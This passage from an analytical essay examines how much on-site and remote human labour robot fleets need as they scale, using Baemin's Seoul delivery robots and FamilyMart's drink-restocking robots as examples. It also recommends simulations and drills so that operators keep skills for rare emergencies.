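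On-site work grows more directly with the fleet. If cleaning, charging and start-up take five minutes a day per robot, 200 robots need about 17 hours of this work a day, or roughly three full-time equivalents, and 600 robots need 50 hours, or roughly ten. Better navigation does not shorten these tasks, so a larger share of the supervision work may fall to people who cannot do it from home or from another country.

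When Baemin launched its delivery robots in Seoul, four robots needed about two remote operators for seven hours each weekday, or about 70 hours of work a week. By December 2026 one operator could cover the whole fleet, but for 14 hours a day, or 98 hours a week if the service runs every day. Baemin therefore seems to pay for more hours of remote supervision than at launch, although each delivery needs far less labour.

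The drinks robots in Japan may soon provide a larger test of the claim. Telexistence, in partnership with the American robot software company Physical Intelligence, is using records of its operators' work to automate part of their job. It is training the robots to recover by themselves from errors, such as a drink that has rolled over inside a display shelf.

The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots* reports that the robots FamilyMart will introduce from January 2027 can put fallen bottles back in place and calculate how many drinks to restock. Operators did both in 2023. But FamilyMart also plans to expand the robots' use from Tokyo, Kansai and Tokai to the whole country. If the share of cases that need an operator fell from 4 to 1 per cent, a fleet four times as large would need as many interventions as before. The jobs may not stay in Manila,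 however, since a company that needs only a few operators saves less from lower wages.

### Keeping skills that people rarely use

As robots become more reliable, operators get less practice with serious problems. Suppose one request in 50,000 is an emergency, such as a robot pinning someone against a wall. The centre with 100 requests an hour would have about 18 emergencies a year, so each of its 34 operators would handle one roughly every two years. A care home with four robots and its own round-the-clock operators would have an emergency about every three years. Each operator there would wait 14 years on average to handle one, and most would leave the job before then.

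Reliable robots also leave beginners with no easy cases to learn from. A new operator could once spend the first week guiding robots around parked scooters. If the robots now manage that alone, the operator's first task may be to help a robot stuck on a level crossing. Companies should therefore provide that early practice in a setting where mistakes do no harm.

*Navigating the Last Mile* recommends virtual training sessions, simulations and on-screen instructions, mainly for operators who do not know the place where the robots work. These methods would also suit rare emergencies. A centre could recreate past incidents in a simulator and send them to operators without warning during quiet periods. On-screen instructions remind operators of the next step but do not help if they have misunderstood what the camera shows, so operators need to practise recognising emergencies as well as following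 the instructions.

Regular practice takes little time compared with the rest of the rota. One hour a month is 12 hours a year for each operator, which adds about a quarter of one full-time post at a centre with seven operators on duty. Care staff need less time but should practise with the real robot, because they cannot learn from a simulator how heavy it is or how to free its wheels. A care home could add this to its fire drills by asking a different member of the night team each time to stop the robot, release its brakes and push it clear of the exit.
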